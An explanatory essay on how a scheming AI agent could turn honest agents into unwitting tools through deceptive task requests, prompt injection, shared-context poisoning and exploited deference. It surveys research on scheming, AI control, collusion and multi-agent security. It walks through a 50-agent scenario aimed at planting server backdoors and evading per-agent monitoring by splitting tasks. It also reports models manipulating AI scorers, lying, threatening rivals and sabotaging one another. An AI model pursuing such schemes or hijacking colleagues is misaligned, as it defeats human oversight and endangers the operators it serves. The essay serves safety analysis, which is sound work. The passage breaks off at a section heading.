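# How a Scheming AI Could Manipulate or Hijack Cooperative AI Agents

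## What a schemer, an honest agent and defense by numbers are

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Companies have begun to run these agents in groups, where one agent writes software and another reviews it. Researchers who study the safety of advanced AI worry that such a group might include what they call a schemer, an AI that hides its real goals and behaves well until it has a chance to gain power. If only one agent in a large group is a schemer, the others far outnumber it, and many people count on that for protection. The protection weakens if the schemer can get the other agents to do its work without their noticing.

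### Schemers and honest agents

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) is the best-known long treatment of scheming. Carlsmith begins with AIs that pretend to have safer motives than they have. A narrower class understands how developers train it and deliberately tries to score well in training. A schemer, in Carlsmith's strict sense, does this so that it or other AIs will have more power later. In the most common version of the story, scoring well keeps training from changing the AI's goals. He compares such an AI to a prisoner in a re-education camp who shouts the slogans as loudly as he can so that nobody brainwashes him into believing them.

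Carlsmith considered a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than a human and aware of its own situation. He put the probability at about 25% that training such a model with ordinary methods would lead it to perform well in substantial part because it was scheming. He based the estimate on argument, and in 2023 he knew of no schemer that had arisen naturally.

A model can game its training and then behave well throughout deployment, though, and another can start scheming only after training. *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, tentatively guesses that about 60% of AIs that scheme in training would never take substantial action to gain power over their developers, and that about half of the AIs that do take such action would not have schemed in training. A company that uses agents therefore needs a broader definition, in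 which a schemer is an AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides this in order to gain or keep power, however it acquired those goals. An AI may also have mixed motives, in which case Carlsmith suggests asking whether it is enough of a schemer to do the things that make schemers dangerous, such as planting security holes in its developer's code for later use.

An honest agent has no hidden goal and tries to do what its legitimate users and operators want. It can still be careless or easy to fool.

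A scheming agent may have honest colleagues because a company may buy models from more than one developer, or run an old version beside a new one, and perhaps only one of those models schemes. Agents in a company are often copies of a single model, though, and if training had put a robust hidden goal into that model, every copy would have it and there would be no honest majority to rely on. Copies of the same model can also diverge in use, because each reads different material and does different work. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that this should be taken seriously. A model might turn hostile only on rare inputs, such as an unusually ambitious real-world task, and tests before release could easily miss that even if the model did nothing to deceive the testers.

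Redwood Research thinks the most plausible near-term route to consistently hostile AI is trouble that starts this way and then spreads to other copies. It still considers this quite unlikely with current models, which are unreliable, bad at stealth and poor at long-term planning. The nearest precedent is when Grok, xAI's chatbot, often referred to itself as MechaHitler on X. That is some evidence that a stray trait can spread through a deployment, but weak evidence about scheming, since Grok did this in public.

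### What an agent reads and whom it obeys

The language model inside an agent takes in a single stream of text. This contains the operator's instructions and the user's request, and as the agent works, the documents it opens, results from its tools and messages from other agents are added. The model also outputs text, and the surrounding software turns parts of it into actions, such as running a command, editing a file or posting a message. The agent's permissions determine which actions are allowed, so an agent that can read a folder can also leak its contents, and one that can release software can release bad software.

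Nothing in the text a language model reads forces it to treat orders differently from information. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases, where engineers can guarantee that the system never runs a customer's input as a command. A language model only predicts the next fragment of text from everything before it. Developers can train it to treat some passages as data, but the training doesn't guarantee that it will. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which an outsider who gets text in front of an agent can use any tool the agent has.

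Developers try to teach models whom to obey. A principal is a person or system whose instructions an agent is supposed to follow. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lists the principals as Anthropic, the operators who build products on the models, and the end users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar "chain of command", which assigns levels of authority to instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Search results and messages from other agents do not ordinarily have that authority.

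It is harder to tell a principal from other sources of instructions in groups of agents. Often, an agent called an orchestrator assigns work to subagents. The orchestrator is a principal, or close to one, for its subagents. But it is also a language model reading text that somebody else may have written, so it can pass on a bad instruction with a principal's authority.

### Unwitting tools, converts and colluders

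Hijacking means getting an agent to serve an outsider's goal while the agent's own goals stay unchanged. The hijacked agent becomes an unwitting tool, an honest agent that advances a schemer's plan without knowing it. For example, an agent might delete log files because a colleague has falsely told it that the files are duplicates and the disk is nearly full. A schemer could instead persuade the agent that the company is better off without those logs, or collude with an agent that knows about the plan and joins in.

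A rough way to tell these helpers apart is to imagine telling each one everything about the scheme. An unwitting tool would stop and might well raise the alarm. A colluder already knows and would carry on. The persuaded agent could do either, depending on whether it would still accept the reasons it was given after learning who supplied them and why.

Persuasion can change an agent's goals, not just a single decision. *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals* addresses the risk that a previously aligned model continues misaligned behavior once it is in use, as agents increasingly inherit goals and context from other models. An agent whose goals actually shifted in this way would no longer be honest, and it might collude with the schemer, which could previously have used it as a tool at best.

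*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines finer categories based on how the influence works. Deception gives the target false premises. Persuasion uses arguments or framings, without lies or threats, to make the target prefer the requested action. Coercion threatens and imposes penalties, which for an AI agent might be losing access to a tool or getting a worse performance score. Deception is the natural way to turn an agent into an unwitting tool. A threatened agent is closer to a reluctant accomplice, because it knows that somebody is pressuring it.

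The same researchers compared deception, persuasion and coercion by having one agent seek an overseer agent's approval for proposals that deserved rejection, in a privacy review, a code review and a check on research methods. Prompts to deceive raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points over the baseline, prompts to persuade by 19 and prompts to coerce by 6. Some of each rise may come from the set-up, because agents with these prompts could try again after a rejection, while the baseline runs ended at the first decision. The agents were also following the researchers' orders, so the results show how well they can manipulate an overseer but not whether they would choose to. Still, if deception works better than persuasion, a schemer has less need to win other agents over to its goals.

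Many later findings about AIs that influence other AIs concern persuasion or collusion, and they apply only partly to hijacking. Sometimes the categories overlap. In another experiment by Smith and colleagues, two research agents shared a forum, a leaderboard and a workspace, and one tried to persuade the other to take up an unproductive line of research. Such changes of direction became 21 percentage points more common. The target knew what it was switching to but presumably not why its partner wanted it to switch, so it was persuaded and also, in a sense, used as a tool.

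Research on human targets uses similar categories. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) consider an AI that manipulates the staff of the company that built it. They expect that employees might help it "knowingly or unknowingly" to copy its own parameters to an outside server. Their framework also allows for bribes. An employee who takes a bribe and knows its purpose is a colluder, whereas one who grants access for a fictitious safety test is an unwitting tool.

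*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents mainly by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that people want to compete may cooperate, which is collusion. The paper adds that in some cases the critical feature is the agents' incompetence or vulnerability, not their objectives. Hijacking is one of those cases. A developer could build agents that would never knowingly help a schemer and still have done nothing to stop a schemer from using them without their knowledge.

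### Fifty agents on one codebase

Suppose a company runs 50 agents on a shared codebase. They take tasks from a common list, change code, run tests, review one another's changes, and read and post on a shared message board. One agent is a schemer with no special permissions. The other 49 are honest and do not know about the schemer. The schemer wants a hidden way into the company's servers so that it can later try to escape human control, a goal that resembles one of Carlsmith's examples of early sabotage. It cannot do this alone, because another agent has to approve every change and only a few of the honest agents can alter the servers.

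Four routes lead to the help it needs:

- It can make a deceptive task request, one that looks legitimate but rests on a false purpose or false facts, such as a request to relax an access rule for a test that nobody has planned.
- It can use prompt injection, placing instructions in material that another agent reads as data and then obeys, much as a job applicant might hide an order to approve him in the text of his CV.
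- It can poison the shared context, meaning the memory, files, forums and code that several agents read and write, with a false record that later readers take for settled fact.
- It can exploit deference, an agent's readiness to accept another agent's claims or assignments without checking them, by speaking as if someone had already approved the work.

The routes would overlap in practice. For example, a false note on the message board is poisoned context, and it does damage because an agent defers to it.

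### What the other forty-nine could do

Defense by numbers is the idea that many honest AIs would detect, resist or outweigh a few scheming ones. A group could do one of these well and fail at another.

The honest agents might notice the schemer and report it. At least one of them has to see the suspicious act, recognize it as wrong and tell a person or system with the power to respond. Large numbers look reassuring because only one agent needs to succeed. If all 49 honest agents examined a bad change and each had an independent 10% chance of spotting the problem, at least one would spot it about 99.4% of the time. If only three examined it, the figure would be 27%. The number of agents that examine the change therefore matters more than the size of the workforce. Independence is also a strong assumption, because agents that share a model, training or context may all miss the same flaw (a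 correlated failure).

The threat of being reported may deter schemers. Carlsmith thinks they might hold back until they were extremely confident of escaping detection, because a schemer caught in the act would give people evidence to warn others with and an example to study. An AI also wouldn't need good motives to report a schemer. By his reasoning, an AI that cared only about its score on the current task would expose another AI's plot if doing so raised that score.

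Honest agents might also outvote the schemer. In a simple majority vote among 50 agents, the schemer would need 25 others on its side. But a company would more likely ask one or two agents to review each code change than have all 50 vote on it. Deceiving a single reviewer could then be enough, while the other 48 honest agents work on other tasks.

The honest agents might also outwork the schemer and repair what it breaks. Forty-nine agents can do far more work than one, which should help a good deal against sabotage spread thinly over many tasks, but little against an act that nobody can reverse, such as copying a model's parameters to an outside server. Redwood Research draws a related contrast between diffuse harms, which require frequent attacks, and concentrated harms, where an AI that rarely sees an opening could still do great damage by starting an unauthorized copy of itself at an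 unpredictable moment.

Hijacking interferes with defense by numbers. An agent that believes a false story has nothing to report, and if it is the reviewer, it approves the schemer's work. It may also work for the schemer without knowing it. If ten honest agents did so full time, the balance of work would shift from 49 against 1 to 39 against 11, although all 49 would still be honest.

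## The case that honest AIs would hold a schemer in check

People who expect honest AIs to hold a schemer in check are usually thinking about more than one company's coding agents. They ask whether very capable AIs could take control of the world from humans, and whether other AIs would stop them. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, have written about using AIs to check other AIs. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has written about defensive technology held by many people and governments. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook (now Meta) for years, holds the simplest version of the view, that good AIs would counter bad ones.

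Karnofsky and LeCun disagree about how dangerous AI is. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky has little sympathy for anyone who puts the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. LeCun called an AI apocalypse "extremely unlikely" in a Facebook post quoted in Muehlhauser's *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016). But their reasons for hope fit together into one argument.

### The shared argument

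None of the four sets it out in quite this form:

1. Most AIs are honest, and together they hold most of the computing power and permissions.
2. A schemer is not much more capable than the honest AIs around it.
3. AIs can inspect one another's work.
4. A schemer therefore has to get its plan past every honest AI that might notice it, while a single alarm could expose it.
5. People, or systems that people trust, act on a well-founded alarm.
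6. So honest AIs will probably catch or defeat a schemer, and a schemer that understands this has a reason not to try.

Reporting a schemer depends on inspection and on someone responding to the report. Outworking it depends on honest AIs having resources and being about as capable as the schemer. None of the four relies mainly on outvoting it.

Karnofsky and Drexler ask whether AIs that nobody fully trusts could still stop one another from misbehaving, and the main danger they discuss is collusion. In a company with 49 honest agents and one schemer, the schemer has nobody to collude with. So if checks and balances can work among untrustworthy AIs, they ought to work better among honest ones, unless honest agents are also more inclined to trust their colleagues.

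### AIs that look for deception

Karnofsky compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a huge company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can't tell honest applicants from manipulative ones. But he might get the applicants to criticize each other, so that he only has to check some basic facts. Developers could similarly train AIs to criticize other AIs' plans, audit their behavior at random and search for security holes.

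The auditors would have different incentives from the AIs they audit. An ordinary AI might earn reward for any answer that people rate highly, while its auditor earns reward for showing that a highly rated answer is misleading. Karnofsky applies the same idea to security holes. An AI with a hidden goal might keep quiet about a hole until it had found enough others to exploit them together. But if its training rewards it only for finding and patching holes, it loses reward by keeping quiet. Developers could also train several such AIs and score each one on the holes that the others had missed. An AI that kept a hole secret would then risk another AI reporting it.

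These auditors might not need to be smarter than people. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, points out that AIs may think like the systems they supervise. An auditor could then spot an opening for deception that people would overlook, because it shares the ability that let the other AI see it. He also proposes re-examining AI-written code that has already passed review, with 100 times the normal effort. A developer could train some auditors to warn only about serious problems, so that a single warning would be strong evidence even if people couldn't follow every detail. A powerful schemer would have to deceive both people and what *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls "a whole variety of other" AIs with different abilities.

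In all of these proposals, Karnofsky relies on AIs to report what they find.

Drexler also relies on reporting in *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), which considers systems that answer questions at a superhuman level and might lie to serve goals of their own. He argues that engineers can make it very hard for several such systems to collude, although many researchers had assumed they inevitably would. A conspiracy is fragile if it needs many members and fails when one defects. It is even more fragile if the members have different histories and opposed objectives, can communicate only through narrow channels, and know little about each other's situation.

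Engineers have ordinary reasons to build systems this way. To get good answers, they would have several different AIs propose solutions and others criticize those solutions, and Drexler writes that any one of these AIs "might disrupt deceptive collusion." They could use fixed models that start each problem with no memory of the last one, which gives the AIs little chance to build up an understanding with each other over many rounds. The AIs also need not share a clock, and without one they would struggle to time a coordinated move.

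Critics answered that twenty minds far smarter than ours would find some way to cooperate if all of them stood to gain. That is a serious objection to relying on untrusted superintelligences, but it is much weaker when the other agents are honest and would gain nothing from the plot. Drexler also argues only that some arrangements of AIs resist collusion, so an example of one that doesn't fails to refute him. For the same reason, his argument gives little reassurance to a company that runs 50 copies of one model with a common memory and message board. Drexler accepts that for some purposes designers must treat several copies as a single source of information.

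### Defenders that keep pace

Honest AIs could also hold a schemer in check by doing more work. In a 2022 essay, Karnofsky suggests that aligned AIs, if companies deployed them throughout the economy, would make it harder for misaligned AIs of similar ability to cause trouble. He says this requires the safe systems, together with the people and resources behind them, to be at least as powerful as the unsafe ones and to stay that way as AI improves.

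Buterin makes the most detailed case for this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its darker ending, a superhuman AI named Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters, lamps and sensors.

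Buterin gives rough estimates for the biological defenses. Cleaner air might cut the transmission of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate detection and quarantine threefold, and even a crude boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these cut transmission about 18-fold, which he thinks would stop any existing airborne disease from spreading. He doesn't expect a clean victory for humans, but a high chance that an attack would partly fail could be enough to deter an AI that already holds a powerful position and has a lot to lose.

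He is similarly hopeful about software. An attacker with exclusive access to a superhuman bug-finder would find many flaws at first. But if developers had such tools too, they would eventually find the flaws before releasing the code.

Buterin's defenses work only if three conditions hold. The local authorities in charge of physical security must not all be "puppets" of the leading AI. That AI must not be able to hack everybody's defenses at once, and it must not control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to build defenses. Buterin therefore counts only the defenders that the attacker has not already taken over.

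LeCun gives much less detail. In an Axios interview reported by The Mary Sue, he said that we have "checks and balances built into society to prevent evil from having infinite power." He said that rules and laws keep the economy from going haywire, and "It will be the same thing for AI." These remarks concern human institutions, but good AIs that counter bad ones would be one more such check. In his half-joking 2016 post, he also wrote that building robots that take over the world would require "many stupid engineering mistakes." If so, schemers should be rare, which supports the premise that most AIs are honest. But he doesn't explain in either the interview or the post how a good AI would recognize a bad one.

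LeCun has since called large language models, the technology behind today's agents, a "dead end" because they lack persistent memory, reasoning and planning, among other things, according to Digital Watch's summary of a discussion with him, *Steering the future of AI* (2025). If he is right, a schemer built on such a model would be less dangerous, but honest agents built on one would also be worse at keeping it in check.

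Honest AIs can hold a schemer in check only if it doesn't get very far ahead of them. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Buterin describes the worst case as a sudden leap that lets whoever makes it find every further improvement before anyone else and "take over everything." Karnofsky advises developers to move in small steps for much the same reason, so that no untrusted AI is ever vastly more powerful than the trusted ones that supervise it. Agents in the same company are often of the same generation, so they would probably be closer in capability than rival superintelligences would.

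### What hijacking does to the argument

The argument assumes, without listing it as a premise, that an honest AI's permissions and labor serve honest ends. Hijacked agents violate this assumption because they stay honest while they work for the schemer. So even if honest agents hold most of the resources, they are not guaranteed to outwork the schemer.

A schemer also may not have to get past every honest AI, since it can choose which ones to ask and lie to them about its purpose. *Response to Holden’s alignment plan* compares Karnofsky's proposal to the separate departments and review boards that organizations set up to check decisions. Those checks can fail in the same way, since a review board given forged documents can follow every procedure and still reach the wrong conclusion.

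Most of what Karnofsky concedes about manipulation concerns the manipulation of people. He worries that advanced AIs might know exactly what to say to get people to do what they want. If one AI accuses another of lying, people may be unable to tell which one is lying. He is more hopeful about AI auditors, since deceiving them might be like deceiving copies of oneself, which could be harder to learn. That is uncertain even for auditors, because a schemer that shares a model with its target is well placed to guess which story the target would believe. Karnofsky's auditors are also trained to look for deception, whereas an ordinary coding agent that gets a request from a colleague is trying to finish a task.

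Drexler assumes that any of his systems may lie, so the AI critics in his proposal have reason to be suspicious. Some of his safeguards against collusion would also hinder hijacking. Narrow channels limit what a schemer can send to other agents, and a system without memory can't carry false memories into its next task. Limiting what each system knows is a more doubtful safeguard against hijacking, because an agent that knows little about the company's plans can't tell when a request cites a security test that doesn't exist.

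Drexler has kept to this general approach. In 2025 his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, listed an essay titled *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he begins by noting that biological evolution produced every intelligence we knew before AI, and that this has shaped our intuitions. But even if AIs want nothing by default, they could still be hijacked, because hijacking requires only that the target follow the wrong instruction or believe something false.

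Buterin comes closest to conceding the problem. In his reply to *AI 2027*, he warns that a powerful AI could subvert top-down defenses and use them for attack, so he would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves." He wants to make targets harder to harm instead of building a central force to find every threat. He also expects some software flaws to persist because human intentions are complicated, though he doesn't think this complexity prevents defenders from keeping attackers out of systems that people's lives depend on. But an agent that already has legitimate access to such a system may misjudge what its principals want, and a schemer could exploit that without finding a bug in the code.

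His answer to superhuman persuasion is to give each person a loyal AI that runs on their own device. The persuader would then face "you plus a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer acting on your behalf." For this to work, the analyzer has to read what the persuader writes without being persuaded by it.

Two months later Buterin warned about a similar weakness. According to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto*, he said that if an AI allocated funding, people would plant jailbreaks (text that gets a model to ignore its rules) and "gimme all the money" wherever they could. AMBCrypto reported that he preferred a human jury assisted by AI models. He added that jailbreaking "is not a binary" and compared milder forms to wearing a suit to look trustworthy while defrauding people. A deceptive task request works in much the same way. Buterin was talking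 about human fraudsters seeking money, and he did not reject using many AIs, but he wanted people to make the final decision.

In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), he writes about how to secure his own AI agents. He describes how AI has moved from chatbots to agents that work for a long time and use hundreds of tools, and he warns readers not to copy his setup and assume it is secure.

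## The case that a schemer could turn honest AIs into tools

A helpful agent acts on the instructions and information that reach it, so whoever controls what it reads gets at least part of its labor. This is a problem for the view that honest AIs will keep a schemer in check, which counts every honest AI as a defender. In the company with 50 agents, the 49 honest ones are possible witnesses against the schemer, but they are also possible helpers for it. Adding 50 more honest agents would increase the number of possible helpers as well as the number of possible witnesses.

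None of these helpers has to share the schemer's goal. Drexler thought AIs would struggle to conspire largely because a conspiracy fails when one member defects, but an agent that doesn't know about a plot can't defect from it. The schemer also doesn't have to promise its helpers a share of the power it hopes to gain, or convince them it would keep that promise.

The more of an agent's input a schemer controls, the more work it can get from that agent. A scheming orchestrator writes its subagents' assignments and could direct nearly everything they do. A scheming peer with no authority might get only one small favor, but that could be enough if the favor is approving a code change.

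Hijacked agents can also be persistent. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026), which tested attacks on several combinations of language models and agent software, found that after a policy blocked an action, the model tried to achieve the same thing another way. The diligence that makes an agent useful to its principals then helps the attacker without further instructions.

### The schemer's advantages

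The schemer knows its plan and the other agents don't. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) compare this to two problems that economists have studied for decades. One is hidden information, as when the seller of a used car knows whether it is defective and the buyer doesn't. The other is hidden action, as when an employer can't see how hard an employee works. Rauba et al. argue that a supervising agent has both problems with its subagents. It hasn't read everything they have read, can't work out their aims from their parameters, and may see only the parts of their reasoning that they reveal.

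An honest agent that gets a request from a scheming colleague is in a similar position, and it usually has less authority to investigate than a supervisor does. If the schemer is the orchestrator, it also decides how to divide the work, so each subagent may see only its own piece. Rauba and colleagues suggest borrowing remedies from economics, such as closer monitoring and pay that depends on results. Bonuses work on employees because employees want money, but it is harder to design a reward for a schemer whose goal nobody knows.

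The schemer can also choose which agents to target. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on groups of agents, assumes that an attacker knows each agent's role and tools but nothing about the model inside, and treats that knowledge as enough to target the most vulnerable agents. A schemer that has worked beside its targets for weeks would probably know much more. Hammond and colleagues warn that an agent could learn another's weaknesses through repeated interaction.

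Some agents may be easier to attack than others even if they all run the same model. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* reports that one model refused about 69% of attacks inside one piece of agent software and 35% inside another. Some AIs have already learned to choose which people to manipulate. Dassanayake and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained to please users learned to manipulate the vulnerable ones while behaving appropriately with the rest.

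If an attempt fails and nobody reports it, the schemer can try again. The earlier arithmetic showed that many independent reviewers were almost sure to catch a bad change, but similar arithmetic also helps the schemer. If each honest agent had an independent 5% chance of falling for a request, at least one of 20 would do so about 64% of the time, and at least one of 49 about 92% of the time. These figures ignore the chance that somebody reports the schemer before it succeeds. They also assume that any agent would be useful to the schemer, but only a few agents in the example can alter the servers.

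A schemer may know how copies of its own model will respond, though this is the most doubtful of its advantages. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical prompts and trained a second on records of the first one's behavior. The first model predicted its own answers better than the second did, which they took as evidence that it has privileged access to facts about itself. But *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work suggesting that models are just better at predicting models similar to themselves. That ability would be equally useful to a schemer, which only needs to predict the agents it works with.

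Other results suggest that the advantage is small. The same paper mentions a test in which models did only marginally better than chance at predicting which of two equally suitable rules they would follow. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that training models to predict themselves did little to improve their reports of their own dispositions. A Llama model's average score on those reports rose from 0.18 to 0.19. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

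A schemer might not need insight into itself if it could rehearse its deception. Hammond and colleagues point out that the same code can run many times on different inputs, which allows tests before an interaction. A schemer that could start a copy of its target could try a false story on the copy first. But exact copies of the schemer would usually share any hidden goal that came from training, so rehearsal matters most when one copy became a schemer during use, or when the honest agents run a closely related model.

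### Threats that use safe agents

Several of Hammond and colleagues' threat models fit a schemer among honest AIs, though they don't write about that case specifically. They describe AI agents as vulnerable extensions of their principals. An attacker can extract a principal's private information from its agent or get the agent to do things the principal would not want.

They also describe attacks that combine agents with different abilities. They cite an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which an adversary had access to a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model whose safeguards no longer worked. The adversary gave the capable model the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a harmful task and gave the weaker model the parts the capable one would refuse. Each model alone succeeded at generating vulnerable code less than 3% of the time, while the two together succeeded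 43% of the time.

The case for honest AIs assumes that a schemer is not much more capable than the AIs around it. This result suggests that the assumption may be true and still give little protection, because a mediocre schemer can get more capable agents to do what it can't. However, the experiment didn't involve a schemer, and its adversary could send the capable model unlimited requests. A scheming coding agent would have to fit such requests into its ordinary work.

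Agents that check other agents are a natural target. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 120 invented documents that mentioned how prompt injections can manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When the model believed that another language model would score the reviews, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases, and it got a score of 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10. It never tried this when it believed that a person would score them. The researchers had supplied the idea, but they hadn't asked the model to attack the scorer. The rate was low, and the model was small and is now old, but the result is still relevant to Karnofsky's auditors because the model attacked only when it expected an AI to read its work.

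Damage may spread from one compromised agent to others, and Hammond and colleagues warn that it can be hard to find where such a failure began. Weak authentication would also allow false-flag attacks, in which one agent makes another look responsible. Hijacking has a similar effect even without forged identities. If an honest agent deletes logs because a schemer told it a false story, the record correctly shows that the honest agent deleted them, and investigators have to trace the story back to the schemer.

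### Safe members and unsafe groups

William Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues more generally in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that safety often fails to "compose". A group may lack a safety property that all its members have, or have a dangerous ability that none of them has. He cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that a group of agents can be impossible to correct even when each agent accepts human correction.

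Anderson's clearest example is the hacking group GTG-1002, whose espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group had Claude break the campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and had other Claude agents carry them out. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch tasks split up in this way. He also cites research by Makins and colleagues in which monitoring each agent's actions separately failed against this kind of attack.

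The hackers in this case were people, but the Claude agents that carried out the subtasks seem to have been unwitting tools. A schemer could do something similar in the company with 50 agents. It might ask one agent to give a test account wider access, a second to copy files to a test server and a third to open that server to an outside partner. Each request would come with a plausible reason, and no honest agent would see all three.

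*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) had warned of attacks like these, and Anderson counts the recent incidents as confirmation. Much of his essay, though, concerns agents that start to misbehave themselves, often because other agents are doing so. These cases show that a group of agents can become dangerous, but since the agents are no longer honest in the sense used here, they are weaker evidence that a schemer could use agents that stay honest.

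Anderson also argues that agents with ambitious goals are more likely to try to influence others, because such goals take more computing power and permissions than modest ones and an agent is less likely to achieve them alone. He says this argument loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on indirect takeover risk from agent swarms. He adds that the evidence so far is mixed, because the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 sought one another out when they got stuck but kept to the modest goal of getting the answers to a test.

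### Yudkowsky's argument is about collusion

The best-known objection to using AIs to check one another is older and different. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that playing AIs off against each other stops working once they can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. He imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals and concludes that they would naturally "cooperate with each other but not with humanity."

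In Yudkowsky's example, one AI designs nanotechnology and another checks the designs. The designer secretly wants to make staples, and the checker secretly wants to make paperclips. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a reason to approve a design that would be disastrous for humans. Yudkowsky says that AIs of human-level intelligence couldn't verify it, so he adds a simpler version in which the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its design. This superintelligence would visibly divide the universe between the two AIs.

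*A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* reaches a similar conclusion and argues that AIs wouldn't need such exotic methods to form an alliance. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a response to Yudkowsky and to a more optimistic book, raises the concern that AIs might keep one another in check while acting toward humans like an unchecked government.

The plot that Yudkowsky describes depends on collusion. An honest checker would have no use for the half of the universe it was offered, and it could report the offer, so honest AIs are a real obstacle to this plot. Hijacking doesn't require a deal, and the schemer doesn't have to be superintelligent, because it only needs the checker to misunderstand the design. Someone could reject Yudkowsky's argument completely and still worry about hijacking.

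### Limited access, exposure and retraining

A schemer can reach only the agents that read what it writes, and those agents can do only what their permissions allow. But Hammond and colleagues point out that agents with restricted access can jointly piece together sensitive information that none of them could gather alone, so restricting each agent doesn't necessarily restrict the group. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* also identifies trade-offs between security and performance, which suggests that companies will be tempted to leave access fairly wide.

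*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* makes the best case for the defender. An attacker has to get hostile content into a channel the agent reads, get the model to accept it, and then find a way to carry out the action. In one configuration, every attack fooled the model, but none led to the action being carried out. A schemer inside the company would already have passed the first obstacle, because writing to shared channels is part of its job. But limits on what an agent can do work even if the agent has been deceived, and the proponents' examples mostly involve systems where such limits were weak or missing.

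Exposure is a more serious problem for the schemer, since any agent it approaches could report it. Suppose each approach has a 5% chance of working and a 1% chance of getting the schemer reported, and otherwise changes nothing. A schemer with plenty of targets would succeed before being reported about 83% of the time (5 / (5 + 1)). If its plan needed four successes, that would fall to about 48%. If the chance of a report were also 5%, the figures would be 50% for one success and about 6% for four. So plans that need many helpers are much riskier, and the schemer's chance of success depends heavily on how often honest agents report what they see.

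The proponents haven't answered this reply. Smith and colleagues found that all the models they tested could turn an overseer's rejection into approval. That is some evidence for the proponents' side, but an overseer that approves a bad proposal is different from a witness that raises the alarm. Anderson notes that there is no evidence of any agent trying to report or stop the Hugging Face attack. He suggests this may be because the agents involved were already misbehaving, in which case the attack is little guide to how honest agents would behave.

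Developers can also retrain honest agents to resist manipulation, but Anderson does answer this objection, arguing that such training may have harmful side effects. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, the model began to lie, form illegal cartels and threaten rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anthropic also blamed training specific to business, and the behavior disappeared when it left out the training responsible, so it is hard to tell how much the resistance training contributed. Anderson also worries that agents trained to resist one another would hold their current goals more firmly and become harder for people to correct. In another Anthropic experiment, Claude agents with conflicting goals in a shared codebase tried to shut one another down and escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware.

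These drawbacks of retraining don't show that it would fail. Anderson himself reports research that found the spread of misaligned ideas between agents is currently easy to mitigate, though he suspects that the researchers' simulations didn't fully capture how a real swarm behaves.

Once a company discovers a single attempt, it can warn all 49 honest agents within minutes without retraining them, which is much faster than briefing and training 49 employees. None of the proponents addresses this directly. But the warning would have to reach the agents through a channel that the schemer can't alter or imitate. Otherwise the schemer could send false warnings and turn honest agents against the colleague most likely to expose it.

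## The case that protection depends on how agents are built and connected

A schemer can fake a company-wide warning only if the message system lets it write under somebody else's name. Details like this matter most to people with a computer security background. They think that honest agents protect a company only if a hijacked agent can do little harm and the agents don't all share one weakness, and that adding more agents doesn't change either condition.

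In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) from ETH Zurich, Google, IBM and other institutions doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They therefore look for designs that stay safe even if an attacker fools the model. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view.

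OpenAI reached much the same position after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI calls limited permissions, isolation and strong authentication "as vital as ever", but warns companies never to assume that any single control is fully robust. It recommends several independent controls for each security goal.

Most of this research concerns outsiders who plant text where an agent will read it. A scheming AI inside the company has an account, a job and colleagues who expect to hear from it, so each of the measures below works less well against it.

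### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

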